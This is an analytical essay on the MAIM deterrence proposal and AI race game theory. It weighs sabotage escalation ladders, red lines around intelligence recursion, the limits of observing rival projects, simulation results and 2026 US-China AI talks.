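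*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to a choice between building superintelligence and not building it. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable. If it would be 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect these figures, because a state that can count on its rival to pause won't lose. That harm matters a great deal when a state doubts its rival will pause, since pausing alone could let the rival win.

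In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find conditions in which a state should pause even if its rival keeps racing. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins after pausing has none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once the harm from a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each state should pause whatever the other does.

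The 8.9 figure assumes, as Tan does not, that a state that pauses while its rival races can still win. Its chance of winning is about 18% in this case, and its system would be safe, so pausing cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. The prospect of catastrophe therefore still affects the choice between racing and pausing. This holds only if a "pause" is a period of maximum caution rather than a permanent exit, because a state that gave up for good would not reduce the risk this way.

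Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", but they think it is growing. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. None of these committed a government to halt any AI development.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They reduce the payoff for mutual racing to 1 to account for catastrophic risks, including preventive war. The dilemma remains, because a state still does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Their case therefore also relies on the claim that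 a state's own choice influences its rival's. If racing provokes the rival to race and restraint encourages restraint, the realistic choice is closer to one between both holding back, with a payoff of 3, and both racing, with a payoff of 1.

### The case against a Manhattan Project and a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues use the premise to argue against both an all-out race and a voluntary pause. Their example of racing is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal, which they describe as a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. According to the news site MeriTalk, the commission's top recommendation was a programme to race to AGI, which its report defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. That is a lower bar than superintelligence, though the difference shrinks if such systems could carry out an intelligence recursion. Axios'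 *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found a broad appetite in both parties in Washington to outcompete China.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a compound in the American desert, filled with chips requisitioned by the government and staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. They argue that China could find and disable the compound, and would not wait to see how the project ended. They describe extreme escalation as the typical outcome and human extinction as the worst foreseeable one.

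In terms of the earlier illustration, a national project that openly sought a strategic monopoly would raise China's estimates of both *p* and *M*, and so make sabotage more attractive. But China would also have to consider *c*, which the United States could raise by threatening to retaliate. According to the paper, powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, rivals have a reason to sabotage these corporate projects too.

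The paper objects to a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the pause. Without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on itself. This fairly describes how mutual racing sustains itself, but mutual restraint can also be stable, and verification would help states reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want verification. They recommend inspections and argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. They deny that they are advocating attacks, and they hope the standoff will eventually give way to a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. That is close to an enforced moratorium, so they object mainly to relying on voluntary compliance.

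Hendrycks and colleagues also admit that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. They want governments to stay close to the standard used before the first nuclear test in 1945, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the real risk lower. A 10% risk would be more than 33,000 times Compton's limit.

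Officials could reach that position without miscalculating. Suppose a state is sure to win if it races and sure to be dominated if it doesn't. It should accept any risk of losing control smaller than *M*/*D*. If domination is a fifth as bad as losing control, the limit is 20%. If the two are equally bad, almost any gamble is better than letting the rival win. To keep to Compton's limit, the state would have to consider domination no more than three millionths as bad as losing control. The belief that most strongly supports sabotage, that domination would be as bad as losing control, therefore supports racing just as strongly. It favours restraint only if a state can trust its rival to hold back, or can force it to.

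## Whether threats of sabotage would be stable, and whether governments act on them

MAIM would restrain states by keeping every large AI project open to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state under pressure gets a chance to back down at each rung.

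Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating. States would tell each other which kinds of project they would attack. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians. They would also leave those data centres unfortified. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other. Inspections would help governments tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary consumer service. Hendrycks and Khoja say minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

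IAPS argues that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, because a state that can watch and disrupt a project through its computers has less need to use missiles.

### Striking first and striking back

MAD rests on retaliation, but under MAIM the threatened state acts first, sabotaging its rival's project before it is finished. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

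Wildeford and Delaney list what makes mutual assured destruction work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons will survive the attack and reach their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. AI development gives no clear signal, rivals may be able to hide it, and nobody knows how well sabotage would work.

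Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges MAIM as if it depended on retaliation. MAIM doesn't need a surviving second-strike force, they argue, and it doesn't need attribution, because the prospect of losing a project can deter a state even if it couldn't identify the saboteur. They also want MAIM to last only until states can agree on an arrangement that is easier to verify.

That answers the points about retaliation, but it makes attribution a problem. Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage to communicate "rising discomfort", and an anonymous attack that looks like an equipment failure can't do that. A state that plans to strike first still needs a trigger, a reasonably clear view of its rival's project and a form of attack that works.

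### Where to draw the line

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis calls the lack of clear, observable red lines the major problem with MAIM. Hendrycks has proposed intelligence recursion as a red line. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a state could react, and that a recursion might finish before anyone responded. A rival could also approach the line by "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make recursion possible, is also hard, because a model trained to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training, in ways they don't fully foresee.

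Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. IAPS gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but the possibility still restrains Russia.

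Ambiguity can deter. But both sides can recognise a blackout or an intruding jet, while the automation of research is a gradual change inside a company. If the human share of the work keeps shrinking, there will be no obvious moment to act. The salami-slicing objection therefore still applies, although it is weaker against a state that is content to start with mild sabotage and see what happens.

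### Seeing what the rival is doing

Even a well-chosen red line is useless if governments can't tell who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch but unreliable guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model that owed much to better algorithms and needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. A government watching only hardware could miss a breakthrough of that kind. It could also mistakenly attack a rival that was buying chips for a national cloud service.

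Secrecy and deception would make both errors more likely. Arnold notes that a state has good reason to understate its progress if it expects to be attacked for being ahead. Spying is provocative in itself, because agents who check on a rival's project can also steal from it.

Inspections would help, but Abecassis thinks it is circular to use the threat of sabotage to obtain them. A state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, and it can't see the activity until the threat has secured inspections. The state could instead threaten targets unconnected with dangerous AI, but Abecassis considers that close to blackmail and says states would have reason to resist it.

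Hendrycks and Khoja think that deterrence can begin with espionage and "mature" into international verification. This makes the circularity less of a problem, because crude intelligence is enough to support a crude threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly treats visibility and the capacity for sabotage as things states can increase to make deterrence more stable. The beginning would be the difficult period, because states would be making threats based on their worst information.

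### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Abecassis expects sabotage to do little more than delay AI projects. Developers can restore a saved version of a model, repair equipment, or move work elsewhere. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace. Even military strikes had not halted AI development in any game Abecassis had seen, though Abecassis calls this "a limited sample".

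This matters because MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, or discouraging an act by making it likely to fail. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that hopes for world dominance may put up with the delay. The threatening state would then have to turn to deterrence by punishment and threaten harm that outweighs the project's gains, for instance by attacking targets outside the AI industry. Abecassis regards that as much more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI*, which favours deterrence over racing, raises the related concern that only the threat of missile strikes would be left if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack.

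Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised another problem in an earlier RAND commentary, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it might as well try to continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The threat would apply to especially risky methods, such as recursion, and would push developers towards safer ones. A rival that insisted on recursion would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good answer to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, because a state that complied would give up only recursion and keep the rest of its AI industry. But it depends on other states being able to distinguish recursion from other AI work.

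### Whether anyone would dare

The attacks most likely to set a project back significantly are also the ones a government would be most afraid to order. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that even a cyberattack carries some nuclear risk, because the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response. IAPS adds that China has a history of "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might mistake a sincere threat for a bluff.

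Rendall and colleagues share this doubt, and cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action shows that states do use force to stop a dangerous technology, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Threats from the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are easier to believe because states already treat cyberattacks as normal, as IAPS notes. However, Abecassis expects actions on those rungs to cause only delay.

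### The pressure to strike early

If governments did become convinced of the danger, they would be more willing to attack and would need less evidence before doing so. In the earlier illustration, sabotage was worthwhile once the chance of superintelligence passed 25%. If the state puts the harm at 500 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 5%.

Suppose one in twenty of a rival's large projects is dangerous, and the state's spies raise the alarm over 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. After an alarm, the project has about a 32% chance of being dangerous. That is enough to justify an attack even when the harm is only 100, although about two in three such attacks would hit a harmless project. If the harm is above 500, a state that felt it couldn't wait for its spies would attack any large project.

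Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's AI work with near paranoia. Arnold describes how the fear could reinforce itself, with each government suspecting that if it seems close to superintelligence its rival will attack, and therefore considering attacking first.

This pressure is weaker when a state can safely wait. If it knows it could still disable the rival's project next month, it loses little by looking for better evidence. That is the best argument for leaving data centres exposed. If a state starts moving its AI work underground, its rivals may attack while they still can. But exposure can't help much if the recursion itself takes only days.

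Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. But they argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, and that MAIM's proposals would reduce those dangers.

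Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the fear doesn't depend on anyone adopting MAIM. Root's one-round model, which ends in mutual sabotage, implies the same. But MAIM also recommends steps such as preparing attacks and leaving one's own projects open to them, and these can make matters better or worse. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with an opaque, heavily fortified race. MAIM looks much better in that comparison than it does against an arrangement in which states exchange information and protect themselves without threatening to strike first.

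### Alternatives

Abecassis accepts both halves of the premise and wants to apply deterrence earlier. States would draw the line at making advanced chips, or at gathering enough of them in one place to train a leading model. Chip factories and very large data centres are easier to monitor than a company's research progress. Drawing the line there would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Threats of force might also be harder to justify, because the targeted facility might never produce anything dangerous. A line based on hardware would also share the weakness that DeepSeek exposed, since better algorithms reduce the computing power a project needs.

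Mazarr takes loss of control and hostile uses of AI seriously, but doubts that one state will suddenly become dominant. His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds three things to the pledges of restraint mentioned earlier. The United States would gather as much intelligence as possible on other countries' AI, keep investing enough not to fall far behind, and make its AI industry and society harder to damage. It would hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure, and make sure it could always retaliate. If China followed the same advice, though, American intelligence would find it harder to see what China was doing. Protecting American data centres would also not stop a rival from losing control of its own system, so the strategy relies heavily on problems arriving gradually.

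RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, takes no position on how quickly AGI will come. It treats the *expectation* of an enduring first-mover advantage as dangerous because that expectation drives an all-out race. It mainly addresses the danger from a rival's success. Like Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller look to the Cold War for ways to stabilise the rivalry. They also want a more resilient AI industry.

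The alternatives conflict directly with MAIM on whether states should fortify their AI projects. Mazarr wants to protect data centres so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which fortifies its projects and rejects transparency gives its rivals ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. This disagreement could cause trouble if two governments followed different advice. If the United States fortified its data centres purely for defence, a Chinese government that thought in MAIM's terms would see this as preparation for a bid for dominance.

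### What happens in simulations

Since no state has faced this choice, some of the evidence comes from games. In Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has run since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives as AI advances. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the frontrunner from deploying a transformative system.

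*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, a scenario from RAND's series of exercises on the arrival of AGI. The participants' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had. Those who believed AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. That supports the worry about striking early, since those procedures also give people a chance to question the intelligence.

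These games and the exercises that Abecassis describes suggest that people who accept the premise will often act on it. They offer much less support for deterrence, because when players sabotage each other and the race goes on, the threat of sabotage has failed. The games also present players with the possibility of transformative AI from the start, whereas real officials would first have to be persuaded of it.

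### What governments have said

American and Chinese leaders have each voiced part of the premise. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which is close to the claim that a rival's success is dangerous, though he concludes that America should win. Beijing has put more weight on control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of the September 2026 White House summit, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". A 2021 Chinese position paper had already warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and upset the strategic balance.

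The September summit followed months of friction. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported in May that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators described the planned talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing the race. These commentators expected more American restrictions, which they thought would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. The talks were the Trump administration's first with China on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

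In its account of the summit, the United States announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Lonergan calls these confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. They include no verification or enforcement, and they don't restrain either country's AI development.

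Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

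All this is evidence of concern, whereas evidence of deterrence would be a threat to disable a rival's project, or a government slowing its own project because it feared such an attack. The public accounts of the talks report no such threat or slowdown, and neither government appears to have adopted MAIM. A channel for reporting incidents would be useful under MAIM, but just as useful under Mazarr's plan. Either country may have secretly prepared for sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect of any competent intelligence service, but such preparations can deter a rival only if it suspects they exist.

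Abecassis asks why states have not already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage if the premise is right. They may not believe it yet. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

That could change quickly. The IAPS analysis gives a 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, the analysis gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying all three gives about 25%, which IAPS presents as the chance that MAIM occurs. But the first two of these personal estimates imply a 42%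 chance of attacks that cause a serious delay, including about a 17% chance that the United States refuses to back down after such attacks.
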